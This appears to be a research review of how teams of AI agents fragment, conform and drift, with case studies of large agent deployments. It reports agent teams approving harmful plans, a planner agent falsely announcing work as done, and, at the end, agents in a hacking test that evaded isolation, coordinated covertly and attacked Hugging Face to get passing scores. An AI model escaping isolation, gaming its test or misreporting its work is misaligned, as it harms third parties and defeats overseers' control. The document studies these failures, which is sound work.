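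The model graders might also have rewarded cautious language rather than harmless plans. To check this, the researchers asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out. The raters did not know which system had written each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, while the model graders gave 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large. Each proposal had only one human rater, and the raters were not ethicists.

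The finding that organisations are "more effective" deserves less weight. The business rubric required graders to mark down a proposal that moved to a "more generic or ethical problem", so an agent that offered the bank a fairer plan automatically lost business points. In the software tasks, a program could hardly do better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The scores show that organisations balanced profit and harm differently, not that they were better at business in general.

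Shen and colleagues also tried telling the agents to ignore ethics. In the consultancy, single agents then refused more often, which widened the gap. In the sepsis task, single agents still would not discharge patients in life-threatening ways, while organisations were more willing to. But single agents building the news recommender followed the instruction and scored about the same as organisations.

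### Limits that nobody wrote down

In the office tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, users stated their limits, but these were lost as agents delegated the work. By contrast, nobody told the bank's consultants to avoid predatory lending. A single agent inferred this limit from the whole request because it had been trained to take such limits into account. When a manager agent split the request into subtasks, it described the work to be done, and any limit it did not write into a subtask tended to be lost.

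The consultancy's records fit this account. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, contributed without considering them. All the agents were copies of the same model, so they had the same values, but the narrow agents did not see enough of the problem to apply them. For example, an agent that only has to project late-fee income sees an ordinary spreadsheet job.

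Dividing the work also changed the software that the agents built. A single agent's news recommender combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters, in 30 of 50 runs, while the team's recommender relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

In one of the team's runs, an agent wrote documentation saying the system would minimise misinformation, while another agent wrote code that ranked the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Misinformation made up 88% of the top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent. The second agent named its ranking a "priority score", which would suit a list of articles for moderators to check, so it may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. Both files make sense separately, so this is a clear case of fragmentation, but it is less clearly an ethical failure because no agent seems to have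 decided that spreading falsehoods was acceptable.

### Objections that changed nothing

Some agents did notice the ethical problems. In the consultancy, they emailed their concerns to colleagues, who were busy with their own subtasks and ignored them. Some of those colleagues left the objectors out of later emails.

In other cases, an objection changed the wording of a plan but not its substance. Agents tended to accommodate one another's requests, so they added caveats to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it. After agents raised concerns about the loan proposal, the organisation added a "compliance documentation framework" that would help the bank defend the same plan to regulators.

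A similar problem arose in the software team, where one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the proposal without mentioning that the two conflicted.

An agent working alone can stop a harmful plan by refusing to write it. An agent in an organisation has less power to stop it, because the communications director can still write the proposal from what the other agents send. This would be true even if every agent saw the whole request.

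Discussion can also change models' moral judgments when they are not dividing work. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gave six models moral dilemmas, alone and in groups of two or three. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit a larger number, all six models judged the harm more acceptable when in a group than when alone.

### A better model or a better organisation?

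Shen and colleagues repeated their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The gap between single agents and organisations was much smaller overall. This could mean that the newer model was more careful everywhere, or that its good behaviour survived the division of work better. To separate these explanations, the researchers fitted a regression to the scores:

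score = baseline + β₁ × organisation + β₂ × Opus 4.5 + β₃ × (organisation × Opus 4.5)

"Organisation" is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent, and "Opus 4.5" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₁ is the gap between organisations and single agents with Opus 4.1, β₂ is the change in a single agent's score after the upgrade, and β₃ is the additional change for organisations. The gap with Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. If β₃ is zero, the upgrade changes both scores equally and the gap stays the same. The table gives the ethics results on a scale from 0 to 1.

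| Setting | Gap with Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Change for single agents (β₂) | Extra change for organisations (β₃) | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | +0.213 | 0.000 | −0.142 |

The gap almost closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task, where nearly all of the improvement was in organisations. In the news task, single agents and organisations improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same. Even there, an organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher than a single Opus 4.1 agent. The upgrade would still have helped a developer who cares about the harm a system does rather than how it compares with a single agent.

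The regression cannot fully separate the two explanations in the sepsis task, because single agents already scored close to the maximum and had almost no room to improve. A model that was more careful everywhere would produce the same pattern. The averages also hide a few proposals with very low ethics scores that organisations still produced with Opus 4.5 in the cases about a car plant and election sentiment.

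### Other models and larger organisations

The gap between teams and single agents has not stayed closed in newer models. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same kinds of task. The AI software team had one project manager and eight coders, and the coders could not message one another. The table shows how many percentage points the team fell behind a single agent. The sepsis score is the share of cases the program caught, and the news score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

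| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore cannot infer how a team of agents will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how the same team behaves on a different task. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable, because the two groups of researchers built their agent teams differently. In the consultancy, Srinivasan and colleagues again found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 and some gaps with Opus 4.7, but smaller gaps with the other three models.

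Shen and colleagues found little or no gap with OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, single agents also proposed unethical plans, which left less room for a team to do worse. Grading the proposals against OpenAI's own specification instead of Anthropic's revealed differences in only some cases, including 1.4 points in the loan case. GPT-5-Mini agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly, so their organisations barely functioned. The results show that the gap is not universal, but for these reasons they are only weak evidence that teams of GPT models preserve ethical limits.

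Larger organisations were not clearly worse than smaller ones. Shen and colleagues randomly generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and connections. Size and structure had little effect on the gap. The share of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered more. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents scored about 0.95 for ethics and teams scored about 0.75 to 0.85, whether they had two, four or eight agents. With Opus 4.5, however, ethics scores fell as teams grew to eight agents.

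For Opus 4.1, most of the loss came from dividing the work at all. This gives limited support to the claim that systems fragment as they grow, and it is not direct evidence about systems with thousands of agents.

### Diffusion of responsibility

People are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Psychologists call this the bystander effect and attribute it to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person can leave it to somebody else to help. Formal theories use "diffusion of responsibility" more narrowly, for an outcome that several parties could each have prevented. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion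 of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that some diffusion is unavoidable when parties decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully.

Srinivasan and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to prevent it in a team. Their main evidence comes from the sepsis task. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. That budget covered only 14 treatments, while catching 95% of cases required at least 27, which raised the average cost to $1,445 or more. The program could not meet both targets, so somebody had to decide which one to miss.

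Each coder in the team built one module. The missed patients became visible only if an agent ran the finished program on real data. An agent that saw them might try to fix the problem, pass it to another agent, explain it away or ignore it. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it.

Across all five models, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams, and these three behaviours together explained 84% of the gap. The gap fell to 18.4 points after the analysis accounted for testing, to 16.8 after it also accounted for discovery, and to 3.9 after it also accounted for attempted fixes. Attempted fixes produced the largest drop, which suggests that teams often failed to act on harm as well as failing to notice it.

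This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof. The researchers observed the three behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the scores. Sonnet 4.6 also had each run's final result when it read the records, which may have biased its judgments, though it had to support each one with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. Agents in that task rarely discovered any harm, and with Mythos Preview, no ordinary team did.

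An agent that stays within its assigned task may be behaving correctly. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote other agents' files whenever it disagreed with them would be dangerous in a different way. The problem arises when every agent keeps to its task and no agent's task includes the safety of the whole system.

Models also differ in how they respond to other agents. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) told models that simulated peers had agreed on an answer that was in fact wrong. With two such peers, GPT-5.4's accuracy on problems based on software repairs fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the wrong answer. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the Claude models changed their behavior in groups and the GPT models mostly did not. The two experiments measure different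 weaknesses, because the first tests whether models resist a wrong answer from others and the second tests whether they take charge of a problem nobody has mentioned.

### Why more review did not close the gap

Adding reviewers is an obvious remedy, and Srinivasan and colleagues tried it in three forms: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and the project manager reviewing everything. A coder could not finish a subtask until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

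The probable reason is that each review covered one subtask. A module that reads patients' records can work perfectly while the finished program sends patients with sepsis home. A reviewer has to run the assembled program to catch this, and fixing it may require changes to other coders' modules. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software team mostly ran existing tests and approved the work. Shen and colleagues suggest that reviewers can even make matters worse, because agents check their own work less when they assume someone else is responsible for alignment. They did not test this, and the analysis of testing, discovery and fixes left out the teams with reviewers, so the explanation remains an inference.

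Making everyone responsible did not work reliably either. Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the system's safety and should fix any problem, whatever its source. In another version, coders had to report concerns to the project manager, who decided what to do. What an agent says about its responsibility may also be a poor guide to how it behaves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents' statements about responsibility in a joint decision were largely unrelated to how they compromised.

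A group chat helped some models. In the sepsis task, Mythos Preview regained 54 of the roughly 60 points it had lost, Opus 4.7 regained 16 of 36, and Opus 4.6 regained none. The most reliable remedy was to give one coder authority over the safety of the whole system and every coder a written safety specification.

### A company that lost track of the cause

Ethical limits can also fail because a group loses the facts it needs to apply them. In *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, Rohit Krishnan (2026) simulated a service company in which five agents led operations, finance, customer success, engineering and risk. An important medical customer had suffered an outage, and the agents had to update the company's official records as evidence about it gradually arrived.

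The outage involved a decision to hold back an approval. The finance agent wrote about "release timing" without naming that decision. The engineering agent worked from finance's note and wrote about the order of releases, leaving out the hold altogether. The operations agent then used engineering's version to update the work order. Each agent had summarised the problem in terms that suited its job.

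Decisive evidence reached all five agents in the fifth round, but they wrote five more reports without correcting the story. In the end, the billing system showed that the clock on the customer's service guarantee had stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to a credit and a review. Krishnan points out that a human manager who did this would be guilty of misconduct. A single agent that worked through the same scenario kept the records accurate.

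Groups can also miss evidence that only one member holds. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, but groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other Claude models 17% to 36%. Krishnan's case is more troubling in one respect, because every agent had seen the decisive evidence.

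Krishnan tried several versions of the simulation before the failure appeared. The agents were cautious when the scenario seemed to invite lying about the cause, and the team recorded the severity correctly when the serious evidence was easy to see. Some early prompts told agents to read carefully and revise outdated explanations, which also kept them close to the truth. In other versions, every agent could read the same lasting memo, and the company behaved like a group editing one note.

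The experiment therefore shows that truthful agents can produce a false official record, but not how often they would do so in an ordinary company. The versions that did not fail suggest that the account became inaccurate because the agents worked from one another's summaries, and that they were much less likely to lose track of the cause when they could all see the original evidence early on.

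## Can agents agree with one another and still go wrong together?

Agents can agree and still fail, as those in Krishnan's simulated company did when none of them corrected the false account of the outage. Suppose all the online shop's agents write delivery dates with the month first, but its courier reads them with the day first. The courier would then deliver a parcel due on 4 May, written 05/04, on 5 April. This is a collective failure without fragmentation, because the agents all use the same date format.

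Larger failures can take the same form. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of how views spread through groups, mentions the danger that AI trading agents could unintentionally act in unison and cause a flash crash, a sudden steep drop in prices. Agents can also share a harmful aim, as did those that jointly attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

Most experiments study something milder called collective bias, a leaning in a group's outcome that differs from the leanings of its members taken singly.

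### The naming game

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured collective bias with the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise. Their version works as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words, such as "his" or "her", without seeing the other's choice.
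3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent adds both words and the result to its memory, which holds its last five meetings.

The program repeats these steps until almost every recent pair has matched or time runs out. The agents start with empty memories and do not know that they belong to a group, so they have a reason to match their current partner but no reason to look for a word that everyone will use.

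Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, using one model per group. They used eleven pairs of words with social meanings, including "man" and "woman", "old" and "young", and "Black" and "White".

Running thousands of live models would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated the groups. An agent's memory can be in only 1,365 states, and they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then ran the simulations from these probabilities. In a check on Phi-4 with a shorter memory, reported in their 2025 preprint, the recorded probabilities differed significantly from the model's live answers in 4 of 64 states, about as many as chance would produce. The simulated groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, who described the study for City St George's, University of London.

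### A bias amplified, created or reversed

In groups of 24, interaction changed the agents' leanings in three ways:

- It amplified some of them. GPT-4o agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that settled on "Mexican" more often than the individual leaning would suggest.
- It created others. GPT-4o agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
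- It reversed others. Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

Single agents of all four models had nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but groups of Phi and QwQ agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

An earlier experiment shows how a bias can arise among agents that start without one. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), Llama 3.1 agents chose between the letters Q and M. In its first meeting, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agents almost always kept a letter that had just matched their partner's and switched after a mismatch, so choices in the second meeting were evenly split too.

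The bias appeared in the third meeting, when agents had mixed experiences to interpret. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. Agents with the mirror-image history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45.1% of the time. The two figures would have been the same if agents had treated the letters alike. Overall, agents chose M 56.3% of the time in that meeting. Later partners then met M more often and had more successful experiences with it, so its small advantage grew.

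### Why large groups become predictable

The same GPT-4o groups that had no initial preference between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. A few lucky matches at the start can decide which word a small group adopts, but early luck averages out in a large group, so a slight but consistent tendency towards one word determines the result.

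Above a critical group size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the favoured word, which Flint and colleagues call the strong word. The critical size was 2 for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ agents choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also change the kind of bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a developer who tested a group of five would have missed it.

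The researchers explain this certainty with an equation for an infinitely large group, where chance no longer matters:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

In this equation, xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the sum represents agents entering it. The shares stop changing when every memory contains only the strong word, or when every memory contains only the weak one. For some pairs of words, agreement on the weak word is unstable, so a small disturbance sends the group towards the strong word. For others, agreement on either word is stable, and the starting point determines the outcome. Since every agent starts with an empty memory, large groups all follow nearly the same path.

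When Llama agents chose between "less" and "more", large enough groups stayed mixed because agreement on either word was unstable. Increasing the group size therefore made the outcome of these games more predictable but did not guarantee consensus.

### When every agent can see the majority

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) instead showed each agent the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again between two options, neither better than the other. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*.

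Most of the models tended to follow the majority, and nearly all fitted one formula for the chance that an agent picks option A:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the share of agents that currently support A minus the share that support B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When β is 0, the agent picks A or B with equal probability. When β is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Full agreement requires a β of about 2 in a group of 50 and about 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

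For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for agreement rose, so agreement became practically unattainable beyond some group size. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

In the naming game, "critical group size" means the size above which the winning word is certain, while in the majority experiment it means the size above which the group stays divided. What agents can see may explain some of the difference, but agents in the naming game also had memories, rewards and far more time. A developer cannot conclude from either result alone that large groups unite or that they split.

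### How a group gets trapped

Models often do have a leaning between two options, and the majority can pull the other way. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied this conflict with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, from renewable energy against fossil fuels to cats against dogs. They added the model's inbuilt leaning, h, to the formula:

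P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

A positive h favours A over B. Suppose β is 2, h is 0.2, and 45 of 50 agents support B. An agent that saw an even split would pick A 69% of the time, but one that sees this majority picks A only about 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% of agents who already support A, so A loses support and the group stays with B, even though its members lean towards A. If h is 0.3 instead, the chance of picking A is about 12%, so A gains support and the group eventually returns to it.

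In general, a group can be trapped if β is above 1 and the size of the leaning is below

h\* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a β of 2, h\* is about 0.27. De Marzo and colleagues checked this boundary by starting groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs of positions for each model. It separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

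More than 60% of the pairs fell in the trapping region for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma agents that started evenly divided always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% started out favouring biological sex classification, the group could end on either side, and when 90% did, it almost always stayed there. On energy, Gemma groups returned to renewables from every starting point.

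The researchers chose these groups' starting positions, so the groups did not drift into the trap from an even split. The researchers found that a group can stay trapped after whatever put it there has gone. If a false report pushed most agents to one side, withdrawing it might not bring them back, even if no agent remembered it, because each would still see the majority the report had created.

De Marzo and colleagues suggest that larger groups may be slightly easier to trap. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, β stayed level or rose a little while the leaning weakened. In the earlier majority experiment, β fell as groups grew, but that experiment used different models and options without social meaning. The effect of group size on conformity therefore remains unsettled.

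They also expect the problem to grow as models become more capable. Larger models tended to have a higher β than smaller ones in the same family, but the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found that frontier models still conform. They asked a model the same question many times and compared its answers before and after showing it an invented consensus.

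### What "misaligned" means in these experiments

Flint and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues both call these outcomes "collective misalignment", by which they mean a departure from the agents' own default preference. Flint and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from a conflict with human values. A group of agents that lean towards cats would count as misaligned if it settled on dogs. Such a reversal could be an improvement if the agents' original leaning was harmful.

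The tasks also leave out most of what agents use to resist a mistaken majority. In the conformity study, an agent had no evidence about the question, no memory and no chance to explain its choice. Rewording the prompt didn't change the general pattern, but it could move some pairs into or out of the trapping region.

Discussion can help when a question has a right answer. In *Collaborative intelligence in AI*, copies of one model discussed questions from the US medical licensing exam. The group corrected 10 of the 19 majorities that were wrong at the start, and only two majorities that started out correct ended in a wrong consensus. But the groups in *The Deliberative Illusion* lost facts as they talked and did worse, so discussion does not reliably correct errors.

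Mixed groups may behave differently from groups of identical models. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026), equal numbers of Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 agents played a naming game, each model starting with its own label. In the representative trial for each model family, the whole group adopted the largest model's label. Smaller differences between agents may change little. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) found that a measure of bias fell only from 0.918 to 0.898 when agents debating investments had slightly different levels of randomness.

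*Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) found that contact between opposing camps of LLM agents affected how far an opinion spread, but that the choice of model determined whether opinions shifted at all.

Models may also already know the naming game from training. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the 2025 results cannot be distinguished from models reproducing what they learned there. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the strength and direction of the bias vary between models. Familiarity with the game could explain why agents converge, but not by itself why GPT groups choose "his" and Phi groups choose "her".

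### How shared error compares with fragmentation

A single agent's first answer does not predict whether a group will develop a collective bias or fragment, and neither does a test at one group size. More thorough tests of one agent can help. Flint and colleagues predicted how their groups would behave from single-agent responses, but they needed the agent's response to every possible memory and a simulation of the meetings. That is feasible when agents choose between two words and remember five meetings, but much harder when they write software together.

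Sharing information can bring the parts of a system into agreement when each has some facts the others lack. But when agents copy the majority, showing them more of one another's choices can make a mistake harder to correct. In that case, it may help to have them judge the evidence separately first.

The two failures also have to be detected in different ways. In the shop's failed release, comparing the tester's warning with the cost-cutter's deletions would have exposed the conflict. Comparing the agents' delivery dates would not expose the error, because the agents all use the same format, so somebody would have to check the dates with the courier.

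## What have the largest agent systems done in practice?

Experiments in which agents divide up a job have used at most about 100 agents. Companies ran much larger systems in 2026, and three cases test the claim that large systems fragment. OpenAI's agents solved a famous mathematical problem. Agents at Cursor, which makes a code editor, built a web browser that partly worked. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face.

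### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which settles the problem as officially worded.

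The effort began on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI set many copies of an unreleased model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems. It divided the agents into groups and let them exchange messages within their group. On the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that a fluid's motion always stays smooth, while others tried to prove that it can break down.

Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

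The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so even if each message had gone to a different pair, only about 5% of the pairs would have had direct contact. This is only a rough guide, because one message may reach many agents. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message, so they probably put far more effort into their own work than into talking to one another.

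Mathematical proof suits a system like this because it needs only one valid chain of reasoning. Most of the agents can fail to contribute without making the proof less valid, whereas the sorting tasks in Silo-Bench depend on every agent's share. Groups trying to prove opposite things did not interfere with each other, and a dead end used up computing time but did no other harm. The Lean check then strictly tested whether the parts of the final argument fitted together, since a proof that relied on incompatible assumptions in different places would not have passed.

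OpenAI's staff did much of the coordination. They chose the problems, assigned the versions and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. They decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after they saw the Euler result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these ideas into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts. Combining the groups' work therefore depended on people, although the ideas came from the agents' own intermediate results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

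How much of the strategy the agents devised themselves is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the Euler equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleges that OpenAI heard about their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, but OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says its Euler proof used a totally different one. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before it was released. If the agents did start from someone else's plan, they had less to work out together, but they still had to carry it out.

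OpenAI's announcement does not describe how the 10,000 agents divided the work or how much of it they duplicated, and it does not compare them with a smaller group running on the same model. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the effort. The run therefore shows that a system of this size can produce one consistent result, but not that the work required 10,000 agents or that 20,000 would have done better. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost of the run in the millions of dollars.

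### How Cursor reorganised its agents

A browser is a harder test in one respect, because its many parts all have to work together. Cursor's engineers tried several ways of organising agents to build one, so the project allows a comparison between them.

Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes an early version in which all the agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated the file. A lock prevented two agents from changing the file at once, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

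Cursor then removed the lock and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for the browser as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of coders had the same problem.

The next design gave agents different roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether another was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems. However, Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the system could move only as fast as its slowest worker, and that agents that had gone in a bad direction could not correct themselves until the next round.

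Cursor therefore combined the planner and the executor, so that one agent could change the plan at any time. That agent now had to plan, research, assign tasks, review code, merge changes and decide when the job was finished. It began to stop at random, do the workers' tasks itself and announce that the job was done when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many roles at once.

The final design was a tree of planners and workers. A root planner was responsible for the whole browser and wrote no code. It could hand part of the project to a subplanner, which could divide that part again. Each worker did a single task on its own copy of the code and did not communicate with other workers. When it finished, it sent the planner that had requested the task a report of what it had done, any concerns it had, and any departures from its instructions.

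More central checking did not always help. Cursor added an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and combined the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor also removed the judge, because the agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to completion.

With the final design, the system ran for a week without human intervention and at its peak made about 1,000 commits, or saved changes to the code, per hour. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), an interview by the software developer Simon Willison, Lin put the peak at about 2,000 agents. They ran in groups of about 300, and each group had its own machine and its own part of the project. Most commits did not conflict, because the planners gave workers tasks that overlapped very little. As in the Navier–Stokes run, most agents did not need to interact with most of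 the others.

### Was the browser coherent?

Cursor deliberately allowed some inconsistency. When it required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole system, because many workers left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another. Cursor got more work done by letting agents commit code with small errors and trusting other agents to correct them. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady, but recommends that an agent clean up a copy of the code before release.

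This approach drew criticism when outsiders tried to use the code. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, the blogger embedding-shapes (2026) found that the program had 34 errors and would not compile, and could not find one commit among the last 100 that compiled cleanly. Agents had also merged changes that failed the project's automatic checks. A compiler rejects a program when, for example, one part calls a function that another part has since changed, so these failures may be direct evidence that the parts did not fit together. Thirty-four errors are few for more than a million lines of code, which is compatible with Lin's account of a low error rate, but embedding-shapes expected more to appear once those were fixed.

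Within days, Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working window. Google's home page and Willison's own site were readable and looked mostly right, with some obvious faults, such as a huge plus sign next to the search button. Cursor's chief executive said that the browser "kind of works", according to Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*. In The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*, Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, was impressed that the system could manage so much code at all, but called the browser bloated and said it was not a good engine.

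Some of the faults look like fragmentation. One agent needed an engine to run JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, while other agents were still building one. It brought in an existing engine to continue its work, intending it to be replaced later. This made sense for its own task, but it left a project that was meant to be built from scratch with both a borrowed engine and a homemade one. Other components were borrowed simply because Lin had never specified which ones the agents had to write themselves. Listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected this problem.

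The agents could also recover from serious disorder. During that later run, they split the code into many self-contained parts, which left the project badly broken, but they got it working again within a few days. This recovery is better evidence of coherence than an absence of errors would be, because it shows that the system could restore agreement among its parts.

It is less clear that using so many agents was worthwhile. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes responded to the project by directing a single agent for three days, which produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines of code. Cursor's browser had about 1.6 million. The two projects had different aims, and a skilled person guided the single agent throughout. Still, the comparison shows that lines of code and commits per hour can greatly overstate what a large system has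 achieved.

At Cursor, 20 agents of equal rank did worse than hundreds arranged in a tree, which suggests that structure matters more than the number of agents. But this was not a controlled experiment, because people rewrote the instructions during the project. Lin found that the instructions mattered more than the model or the software that coordinated the agents.

### Agents that organised themselves

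In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI intended to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents worked together. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

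Nobody had given the agents a common goal, but a flaw in the test made many agents' tasks impossible to complete in the permitted way, and these agents looked for another way to get a passing score. The agents were also similar from the start, since about 95% of those involved in the attack were copies of one unreleased model.

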